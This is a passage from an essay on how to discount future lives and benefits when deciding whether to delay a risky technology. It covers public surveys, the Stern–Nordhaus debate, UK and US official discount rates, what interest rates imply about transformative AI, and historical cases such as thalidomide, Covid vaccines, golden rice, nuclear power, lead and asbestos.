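In 2003 Frederick showed how much these results depend on the wording of the question. He gave 401 people the choice between saving present and future lives, worded in several ways, and under many of the wordings people showed no preference for the present generation. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version, in which people chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty percent chose to spread the lives evenly.

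Both programmes save 300 people, so anyone who gives later lives even slightly less weight, and considers nothing else, should choose the first. But people who prefer equal shares have a separate reason to choose the second. Graham and colleagues looked into this by surveying nearly 10,000 British adults between 2013 and 2015. They offered about half of them three health policies, each saving six million lives in total, and tried two versions of the list.

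| Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generation (millions) | Chosen when equal shares were on offer | Chosen when they weren't |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 54% | Not offered |
| 1, 2, 3 | Not offered | 51% |

The remaining respondents had no preference. A liking for equal shares can't fully explain the choices, because 73% still chose a policy that favoured later generations when no equal option was available. However, the most popular policy in both versions was also the least extreme, and people often pick the middle of three options. When Graham and colleagues asked the rest of the sample about preventing floods instead of deaths, the share who put their own generation first rose to about 30%.

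Family ties probably affected the answers. On saving lives, the odds of favouring their own generation were about 1.5 times as high for people who had never been parents as for people who had already raised children. This is roughly what we would expect from Mogensen's kinship argument. It also means the survey measures something other than how much people discount benefits that arrive later. A ten-year delay mostly shifts benefits within the lifetimes of the same three generations, so a woman could want her grandchildren to get an equal share and still much prefer a treatment in 2026 to one in 2036.

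People's general statements about the future may not match the trades they would make. In a survey reported in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, older respondents were slightly more likely to agree that people in need now should come first. But when asked how many future lives people would have to improve to justify giving up improvements to 1,000 present lives, about 26% of those aged 35 and over answered 1,000 or fewer, giving future lives at least as much weight as present ones, compared with about 7% of younger respondents.

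### Public preferences and moral weight

Cropper and colleagues found it "comforting" that the public discounted lives at about the same rate as money, because American budget officials wanted regulators to discount both at the same rate. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned a set of rules on asbestos products, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had discounted the costs but not the lives it expected to save.

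The surveys only weakly support the budget officials' case for discounting later lives. Many respondents chose to save people now because they expected technology to rescue the others later. Parfit's reply about uncertainty also applies here, so an official should estimate the chance of such a rescue separately. If she also discounts the later lives at 11%, she counts that chance twice.

Results that favour the future need the same caution. That 54% of British respondents chose equal shares doesn't prove that later people deserve equal weight, any more than the American responses prove that they deserve a third. A government planning a ten-year delay could use such surveys to judge whether voters would tolerate it and which descriptions of it they would accept, but it would still have to decide on other grounds how much a death in 2036 matters.

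## Discount rates used by economists, governments and markets

Governments have to choose a discount rate whether or not the public agrees on one, and economists have long argued about how. The best-known dispute began in 2006, when Nicholas Stern called for deep and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions in a review for the British government. William Nordhaus, an American economist whose models supported a slower start, replied that Stern's conclusion depended on a very low discount rate.

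### Stern and Nordhaus

Both economists used the Ramsey equation, which adds pure time preference (δ) to a term for growing wealth (ηg), but with different values. The growth rate shown here for Nordhaus is a round figure for the first decades of his model.

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | £100 in 10 years | £100 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £87 | £25 |
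| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £58 | 41p |

A benefit ten years away is worth about 1.5 times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's, while a benefit a hundred years away is worth 60 times as much.

Pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates. The rest comes from the wealth term, which doesn't apply to years of healthy life. A year of life ten years away keeps 99% of its value with Stern's δ and 86% with Nordhaus's. This difference is still enough to change a decision about risk. In the earlier timing example, where a launch has a 20% chance of failing and the risk falls by a tenth each year, a planner with Stern's δ would wait 29 years and one with Nordhaus's would wait four and a half.

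Stern chose his values on ethical grounds. He saw no reason to give later people less weight, apart from the small chance that they will never exist. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that the return on capital in his model matched the returns investors earn.

His strongest argument for doing so is that a project earning 1.4% does less for later generations than the same money would if it could earn 5.5% elsewhere. He also gave an example to show what Stern's values imply. Suppose scientists discover a flaw in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards, for ever. With Stern's δ and η, people today should be willing to give up 56% of a year's world consumption to fix it. If δ were 1.5% instead, with η unchanged, they should give up only about 0.3%. Most people would find 56% hard to accept, although a defender of Stern could answer that a permanent loss is very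 large in total.

The best reply to Nordhaus is that 5.5% is the return on risky investments, part of which compensates investors for the risk. Safe government bonds pay much less. As Parfit pointed out, the higher return also helps the people harmed by a delay only if someone invests the money and passes it on to them.

Another problem with using observed returns to judge a delay is that they may show the sum of δ and ηg but not the size of each. An earlier version of Nordhaus's model had δ at 3% and η at 1, which gives 5% with growth of 2%, close to his later rate. The two versions discount money at almost the same rate but years of life at different rates, because only δ applies to years of life. In the timing example, a planner with δ at 3% would launch at once instead of waiting four and a half years.

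Neither economist's discount rate includes the danger of launching the technology, so a planner who discounts the benefits at either rate has to count any gain in safety separately.

### Surveys of experts

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what real interest rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. The average answer was about 4%, the median 3% and the most common 2%. The standard deviation was about 3 percentage points, so answers of 1% and 7% were not unusual.

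Weitzman asked for a single number, so his results don't show why the economists disagreed. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. They asked for the risk-free rate for public projects whose effects last more than a century, and for its components separately. Individual recommendations ran from 0% to 10%, but the median was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Most didn't follow the simple Ramsey equation, so putting their components into it often doesn't produce the rate they recommended.

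The experts agreed less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 1.1%. In the timing example, the median implies waiting 14 years and the average implies waiting seven. Someone who wants to defer to the experts on a ten-year delay therefore has to choose between the median and the average first.

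Nesje and the same colleagues (2023) then compared economists with philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The two professions recommend similar overall discount rates, which lead to similar climate policies, but their reasons differ. This agreement is reassuring for anyone setting a carbon tax, which depends on the overall rate. It is less useful for assessing a delay to a medical technology, because two people who both recommend 2% can disagree about how much of that rate is pure time preference.

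### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for distant dates

Weitzman also showed that disagreement about the discount rate affects the far future much more than the next decade. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Averaging a future benefit's present values at those two rates gives a different result from discounting the benefit at the average rate of 3%.

| Years ahead | Value left at 1% | Value left at 5% | Average | Single rate with the same result |
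|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 76% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.005% | 7% | 1.3% |

At a 5% discount rate, a benefit a hundred years away is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. The further ahead we look, the closer the effective rate gets to the lowest rate we consider possible. Weitzman used this reasoning to turn his survey of economists into a schedule of discount rates that starts at 4% for the first five years, falls to 1% after 75 years and reaches zero after 300.

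Uncertainty about the discount rate has little effect over ten years. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a benefit ten years away keeps an average of 76% of its value, compared with 74% at a constant 3%. But a technology may go on producing benefits for centuries, and then uncertainty matters a great deal. At a constant 3%, a benefit of one unit a year for ever is worth 33 units, and a ten-year delay loses 8.6 of them, or 26%. With an equal chance of 1% or 5%, the benefit is worth nearly twice as much, 60 units, but the delay loses almost the same amount, 8.7 units, or 14%.

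This changes how much safer the technology must become to justify the wait. If a launch today has an 80% chance of success and a failure loses the whole benefit, no safety improvement could justify a ten-year delay at a constant 3% discount rate. With the two possible rates, raising the chance of success to about 94% is enough to justify the delay.

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the effective rate rises with time if we average how much an investment grows instead of how much a benefit shrinks. Over a hundred years it would be 4.3% in this example instead of 1.7%. He and Weitzman showed in 2010 that the two methods agree once we account for how much people will need the money in each case. The effective rate then falls with time, provided that whichever rate turns out to be right persists.

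In their 2026 review for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth are too small and short-lived to lower long-run rates much. The possibility that growth settles permanently at a lower level is a stronger reason for rates to fall. Allowing for this, they estimated that the safe rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a century. Their recommended schedule stays flat for the first 30 years.

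### The British rate after October 2026

According to HM Treasury, British officials based their discount rate on the returns available to private investors until 2003, when they switched to a rate derived from society's preferences. For more than twenty years after the switch, they used 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project or policy, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125.

In September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the main discount rate to 3%. It wanted to give transport, housing and social projects a "fairer hearing", Parashuraman reported for Reuters. On 28 October it revised *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2013), its manual for judging public projects. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

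The change has little effect on a benefit ten years away, raising the present value of £100 from £71 to £74.

Freeman and Groom's 3% discount rate starts with pure time preference, which they left at 0.5% while admitting that good estimates of it are scarce. They raised η from 1 to 1.25 and lowered expected growth from 2%, the average for 1949 to 1999, to 1.5%, which gives a rate of 2.4%. They then subtracted half a percentage point because people save more when they fear a deep slump, leaving 1.9%. Inflation-protected government bonds were paying between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, so they rounded the safe rate to 2%. Finally, they added 1% for the risk that a typical project does worst when the economy does.

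In Britain, the ethical and market methods now give nearly the same discount rate for safe benefits. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* urged the Treasury to keep the ethical method, and the review agreed. There is more disagreement about how much to add for risk. For an average public project, Freeman and Groom put the extra return for risk at 0.5% using a model of welfare and 1.9% using market prices, and settled on 1%.

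The old rate also included 1% for catastrophe, which covered the risks of extinction, individual death and project obsolescence in unstated proportions. The 1% was therefore not an official forecast of extinction, which would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. Freeman and Groom wanted to keep the 1% but make it purely a premium for economic risk. They would leave out individual deaths and account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits.

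They also recommended a rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society from disasters, such as pandemic preparations. These projects do the most good when people are poorest and an extra pound matters most to them. Under this schedule, £100 of benefit would count as £86 after ten years and £34 after a hundred, compared with £74 and £8 for ordinary projects.

A decision to hold back a dangerous technology looks like this kind of project, because its benefits come in the cases where an early launch would have gone badly. The reasoning works for disasters that leave people poor, such as a collapse of the financial system or the power grid, but not for extinction, which would leave no survivors to whom an extra pound means more. The case for preventing extinction rests on all the life it saves, which adjusting the discount rate for consumption doesn't measure.

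Freeman and Groom would replace the separate 1.5% discount rate for health with a price for health that rises each year. If the price rises by 2% a year, which they consider an acceptable default, a health benefit ten years away would keep 91% of its value at the new 3% rate. If it rises by 1.5%, in line with their growth forecast, the benefit would keep 86%, the same as under the separate rate. The university's announcement did not list the recommendations that ministers rejected, so it doesn't show whether the separate rate will remain.

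Some health economists doubt that money is a good model for health. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes points out that people can't save or trade health as they can money, and thinks many would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health later. If he is right about that, a ten-year delay in a treatment for old age may bother a forty-year-old very little, but a patient who dies before the treatment arrives would still miss its benefits.

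### Decisions that cannot be undone

Freeman and Groom's 3% rate is meant for ordinary projects, not for ones that could transform the economy. The IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a commentary on the review by British actuaries, raises the question of how governments should assess investments that could change society as a whole.

For irreversible harms such as extinction, Freeman and Groom prefer real options analysis, a method that puts a value on keeping a choice open. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) recommends it for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that does 200 worth of harm. Launching now has an expected value of 80 − 40 = 40. If ten years of research would reveal for certain whether the technology is safe, the government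 could wait and launch only if it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of 100 in ten years is worth about 74 today, so waiting has an expected value of 80% of 74, or about 60, and is the better choice.

If failure would lose only the benefit, launching now would be worth 80 and waiting would be worth 60. Waiting is better when a disaster would do more than about 102 in harm. In this example, the size of the possible disaster and the chance of learning something matter more than whether the rate is 3% or 3.5%. The Treasury warns that the method requires estimates of probability, which can make an analysis look more accurate than it is. That warning applies strongly to a new technology whose failures nobody has observed.

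### American rates and the 2025 reversal

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget on the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version left open the dispute between the two methods of setting a discount rate and told agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflected what savers earned on government bonds after inflation, and the higher one reflected the return on private capital before tax.

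In November 2023, OMB lowered the discount rate in Circular A-4 to 2% (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*). Eight outside experts had reviewed the draft, including Cordes, who supported a revision with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026). The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version.

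OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March 2026 for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. They don't apply to regulations, so they don't change the 3% and 7% rates used for those.

| Guidance | Rate for the first ten years | Value left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| UK before October 2026 | 3.5% | 71% |
| UK before October 2026, health | 1.5% | 86% |
| UK from October 2026 | 3% | 74% |
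| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | 74% and 51% |
| US, 2023 version | 2% | 82% |

Suppose a regulation would delay a technology by ten years to make it safer. The technology again has an 80% chance of success today, and failure would mean losing only the benefit. At the 2% rate of 2023, the delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance above 97.5%. At either of the restored rates, even certain success would not justify the delay. The change of government reversed the answer without any new evidence about the technology or about how people value time. Agencies could avoid this by counting the deaths a failure would cause, which would justify many delays at any of these rates.

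### House prices and very distant benefits

Property prices in England and Singapore give some idea of how people value benefits more than a century away. Buyers there can own a flat outright, as a freehold, or buy a leasehold that ends after a fixed number of years. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found that leaseholds with about a hundred years left sold for over 10% less than similar freeholds.

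That gap is the price of everything the home will provide after the lease ends. If rents grow at rate g and buyers discount them at rate r, the share of a home's value that comes after T years is

exp(−(r − g) × T)

If rents more than a hundred years away account for 10% of a property's price, the discount rate must exceed the growth rate of rents (r − g) by 2.3 percentage points. Allowing for slow growth in rents, Giglio and colleagues concluded that buyers discount benefits a hundred years away at less than 2.6% a year. At Nordhaus's 5.5%, with rents growing by 1% a year, those distant rents would account for only about 1% of the price, a gap few buyers would notice.

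This is good evidence because people paid real money, but they were buying homes, not making policy. Most will sell long before the lease ends, so each buyer mainly cares what the next one will pay. Ground rent and disputes with the landlord may also lower the price of a long lease. But Giglio and colleagues found no such discount on leases of more than 700 years, which suggests that these problems don't explain much of the price gap.

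The result also doesn't give a rate for the next ten years. Average returns on housing are well above 2.6%, so buyers seem to discount near benefits more steeply than distant ones. And a home's price reflects how people value rent in a world that continues much as before. Comparing the prices of two flats can't show how much someone values that world continuing, which they need to know when deciding whether to accept a risk to it.

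### What interest rates imply about transformative AI

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used bond markets to study survival more directly. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a working paper that developed from a 2023 online post, they argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. The paper supports this with evidence from several countries that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth.

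Suppose the safe rate is 2%, with δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25. If investors were certain that consumption would grow by 10% a year for the next decade, the rate would be 0.5% + 1.25 × 10%, or 13%. If they saw only a 10% chance of such growth, and otherwise expected 2% to remain the right rate, the ten-year rate would be about 2.7%. If they instead saw a 10% chance that everyone dies within the decade, the ten-year rate would rise from 2% to about 3.1%.

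British ten-year bonds were paying 1.7% after inflation in June 2026, so their buyers probably didn't think either outcome was likely by 2036. But the evidence can't rule out a chance of a few per cent, because nobody knows the normal rate to within half a point. Freeman and Groom note that real yields on British government bonds were far from the Treasury's safe rate in recent years, partly because of quantitative easing, the central bank's large purchases of bonds.

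Rates can also move for other reasons. For example, people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which could lower rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a standard model, this means investors expected slower growth or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. The sample of releases is small, so this is weak evidence about what investors believe, but it shows that news about AI need not push rates up.

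Even if investors' expectations could be read accurately from market interest rates, those rates would be a poor guide to how much a delay matters. If rates rose to 5%, investors might be expecting either a boom or a catastrophe. A planner who used the new rate would discount benefits delayed by ten years by the same amount in both cases, although a boom is a reason to hurry and a catastrophe is a reason to wait. The rate would also depend on her own decision, because if she announced a ten-year delay, investors would expect either outcome later and the rate would fall again.

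## Technologies that arrived late or too soon

Economists and doctors have estimated how much harm people did by delaying or rushing technologies in the past. The discount rate matters in only a few of these estimates, and most depend far more on what would have happened if the timing had been different.

### Thalidomide and slower drug approval

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing and shortened limbs in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew it.

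Fourteen months of delay spared the United States most of the thalidomide disaster. The drug caused malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where doctors had received samples. West Germany, with about a million births a year, had roughly 5,000 cases in four years of sales. The United States had over four million births a year, so one year of sales at the German rate might have harmed about 5,000 American children. This estimate is crude because sales would have taken time to build up. Discounting does not affect the estimate, because the harm would have come within months.

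Thalidomide is less clearly a case for slow approval in general. Kelsey's early doubts were about thin data and nerve damage in adults, and the decisive evidence of birth defects came from countries that had already approved the drug. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned of the danger that way. The drug also proved useful later. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

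In 1962, Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Approvals of innovative drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. By the mid-1970s, developing a drug took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared what patients saved by not buying useless drugs with what they lost because fewer good ones appeared. The losses were far larger, and the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. According to the magazine Reason, he estimated that delaying a drug like streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, would cost around $1 billion, while two more years of testing that prevented a disaster like thalidomide would save about $100 million. He thought the delay was at least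 as likely as the prevented disaster. He measured his main result in money rather than in lives at different dates.

The argument's weak point is its comparison of drug innovation before and after the 1962 law, because other things changed too. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that research also yielded fewer new drugs in Britain during the 1960s, though the decline was milder. The law probably caused some of the American slowdown but not all of it.

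A later change in the opposite direction gives better evidence. From 1992 drug companies paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews, and over the next decade typical review times fell from about two years to little more than one. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. They reached that maximum by attributing every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

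The gap is less certain than it looks. The life-years gained were converted from economic gains rather than counted from patients who survived. In dollars, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the greatest possible safety cost at $5.6–16.6 billion, so the two nearly balance in the worst case. The figures also leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Discounting hardly affects the comparison because reviews were shortened by only about a year.

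### What a year was worth in the pandemic

Before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine to be developed was the one for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. Much of the extra speed came from money rather than lower standards. Companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, but they overlapped the stages and began manufacturing before they had results, with governments covering much of the financial risk.

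Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022) modelled the Covid-19 pandemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020, based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on all deaths above the normal level. By this estimate, nearly all of those people would have died if the vaccines had arrived a year later. That is an average of 1.2 to 1.65 million deaths a month, but a one-month delay could have caused more or fewer, depending on when each wave of infection came.

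The main criticism is that the model doesn't fully capture how people would have behaved without vaccines. Governments and individuals would probably have reacted to millions more deaths by closing more places or staying at home. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) assumed lower death rates from infection and estimated that vaccines saved only about 2.5 million lives, or 14.8 million life-years, up to late 2024. Neither headline count of deaths averted involves discounting, which would make little difference over one year. The disagreement about what would have happened without vaccines changes the estimate several-fold.

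*Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, describes the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 as "unprecedented". A delay doesn't necessarily keep people safe, because they may take unproven treatments while they wait for approved ones. Mulligan also argues that studies of drug regulation should count these treatments.

### How sure a regulator should be

The FDA usually demands a trial result so strong that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of producing it. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether that threshold should be the same for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in detail in an earlier version of the work.

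They start with even odds that a drug works. If it doesn't work, it still has side effects, which cost each patient c₁. If it does work, rejecting it costs each patient c₂, which depends on how severe the disease is. The expected cost of a trial is then

½ × (N × c₁ × α + n × c₁) + ½ × (N × c₂ × β + n × γ × N × c₂)

Here N is the number of patients who could take the drug, and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a good one is β. The second term is the harm that a useless drug does to the patients who test it. The last term is the harm from delay, because a larger trial makes everyone wait longer. With γ at 0.00004, adding another thousand patients to each group does 4% as much harm as rejecting a good drug would.

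A larger trial reduces the chance of approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one, but it lengthens the wait. Making the threshold easier to pass lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo choose the trial size and threshold that minimize expected harm.

They measure severity from American data on deaths and disability, on a scale where 1 is death, and set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug. We can also calculate how likely a drug must be to work before approving it does more good than harm. This threshold, c₁/(c₁ + c₂), is in the last column of the table.

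| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) | Chance of working needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

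For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug does ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one, so a regulator should approve even a drug that probably doesn't work. The usual standard is much stricter. If a drug has an even chance of working before a conventional trial, and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting a good drug, then a drug that only just passes has about a 75% chance of working. For prostate cancer, which existing treatments already make less deadly, the usual threshold is too lenient. In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold, measured as the chance of approving an ineffective drug, at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

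The results depend on some doubtful assumptions. Real drugs don't all have the same side effects, and a drug that works rarely removes the whole burden of a disease. An easier standard might also lead companies to submit weaker drugs, and then the odds before the trial would no longer be even. But the broad conclusion, that people with nothing else to try should accept weaker evidence, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

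The formula has no discount rate, so a patient who goes untreated later counts as much as one who goes untreated sooner. Delay does harm in this formula because patients go untreated.

### Golden rice in India

Golden rice carries added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but a decade later India had still not approved any.

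Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, compared launching Golden Rice in India in 2002 with launching it in 2012. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life-years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity. India lost about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. In their pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would prevent only about 204,000 a year, or 9%.

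The ten-year delay led to the loss of 2.04 million life-years without discounting. A 3% discount rate, twice the rate the British Treasury has used for health, reduces that loss by 30%, to 1.42 million. The reduction is probably that large because farmers would have adopted the rice gradually, so part of the loss falls after 2012. But as with any long-lasting benefit, discounting also raises the share of the programme's total value lost to the delay, to about a quarter at 3%.

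Wesseler and Zilberman then asked what could explain India's caution. In their model, the government fears some extra, irreversible cost from the rice and can wait to learn whether the fear is justified. If it expects to wait ten years and thinks the odds are even, waiting is rational only if the feared cost is at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of the programme itself. This figure shows only how large a rational government's fears would have to be, though they interpret it as a measure of the opposition's power. A government that delayed out of inertia or to please voters might have had no such cost in mind.

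Critics object that Golden Rice wasn't ready in 2002, and that supplements and better diets could solve vitamin A deficiency anyway. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that breeders had expected the rice to be ready, and that regulation slowed their work. Approval applied to one genetic insertion at a time, so breeders had to cross a single approved line into local varieties instead of developing many at once. They also note that the alternatives had existed for years without ending the deficiency in India. This answers the second objection well, but the first is harder to dismiss because breeders' forecasts are often too optimistic. If technical problems alone would have delayed the rice until 2007, regulation caused only about half of the delay.

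### Nuclear power and the coal that replaced it

In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that without reactors, coal would have generated about 95% of the same electricity and gas the other 5%. By their figures, coal causes about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity a few hundred thousand homes use in a year.

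"Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power" (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year in the 2000s. Going without it for that decade would therefore have meant about 760,000 more deaths. The paper's death rates range from a quarter of the central figures to four times them, so the loss could be between 190,000 and 3 million lives. These figures measure the benefit of plants that were built, but they give a rough idea of the effect of a ten-year delay. The paper doesn't discount future deaths. Doing so would shrink the total but couldn't reverse the conclusion, since the paper attributes only 4,900 deaths to nuclear power from 1971 to 2009.

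The choice of replacement matters more. If gas had replaced every reactor, the 1.84 million would fall to about 185,000. Kharecha and Hansen defend coal as the more likely substitute because coal plants are closer to nuclear plants in size, cost and hours of operation.

Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, object that renewables and energy efficiency can do more in the near term, that nuclear power is expensive and adds to the risk of nuclear weapons spreading, and that the cancer estimates are flawed. Mark Jacobson, one of these critics, also counts against nuclear power the pollution from fossil fuels during the 10 to 19 years he allows for planning and building a reactor. Kharecha and Hansen point out in *Response to Comment* (2013) that France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from 8.5% to over 70% in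 the ten years from 1977. Most of the objections concern future plants, so they do little to weaken the estimate for the past. The objection about weapons is an exception, because one nuclear war made more likely by civilian reactors could outweigh all the lives saved.

After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, democracies almost stopped building reactors. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) used satellite measurements of pollution to estimate that the slowdown has caused the loss of 318 million life-years worldwide. They say the figure shouldn't be taken literally, and it does look too high. If each death from pollution shortens a life by ten years, the figure amounts to about 32 million deaths, 17 times the number Kharecha and Hansen think all the world's reactors prevented up to 2009. Makarin and colleagues also couldn't put a value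 on the accidents that a smaller industry avoided.

Their evidence on safety is more useful for judging delays. Public fear of reactors led utilities to build few new plants, so they kept old ones running past their planned retirement. Incident reports show that such plants have more accidents.

### Lead and asbestos

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The following year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public slowly. Sales stopped while a government committee examined 252 men for signs of harm. The committee found no good reason for a ban but urged further research, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s and finished in 1996.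 In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that lead exposure, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. They compared people's likely childhood lead levels with the levels expected without the exposure. The estimate depends on reconstructed levels for people born before national blood tests began, and on studies that may not fully separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. The researchers didn't discount the losses, which begin in childhood and last for life.

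Waiting ten years in 1923 might not have prevented this, because researchers convincingly linked low levels of lead to children's intelligence only in the 1970s. A pause would have helped if governments had used it to fund independent research, or if companies had used it to develop other additives, such as ethanol, which engineers already knew about.

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last types until 1999. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) cites a Dutch estimate for a ban in 1965, when a link with a fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs was plausible but unproven. A ban then would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected in the Netherlands by 2030. The Dutch ban came 28 years later, in 1993. Critics can fairly say that hindsight makes 1965 look like the obvious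 date, and that the count of cases leaves out any fires that asbestos prevented.

Discounting would lower this estimate considerably, because the cancer usually appears 30 or 40 years after exposure. At 3% a year, 34,000 cases occurring 35 years later count as about 12,000, and at 1.5% as about 20,000. An official who discounted lives at 3% in 1965 would have had a much weaker reason to act.

### Why these cases can't settle a larger risk

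People choose cases like these after they know the outcome. Golden rice is famous because the delay looks foolish, and thalidomide because haste led to disaster. Few people remember products that regulators delayed and that would have done harm, or products that companies rushed out without trouble. The famous cases therefore can't show whether caution is usually the better choice. The study of faster drug reviews is less open to this objection because it covers all the drugs submitted under a policy, rather than one chosen for its outcome.

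The harms also had limits, because people could still correct the mistakes. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide within days of the decisive warning. In 2021 several countries stopped giving one Covid-19 vaccine to younger adults within weeks of the first reports of rare blood clots. Lead in American children's blood fell by more than 90% after the switch to unleaded petrol. The victims didn't get their lives or health back, and about three quarters of the benefit lost with golden rice was irreversible in the same way.

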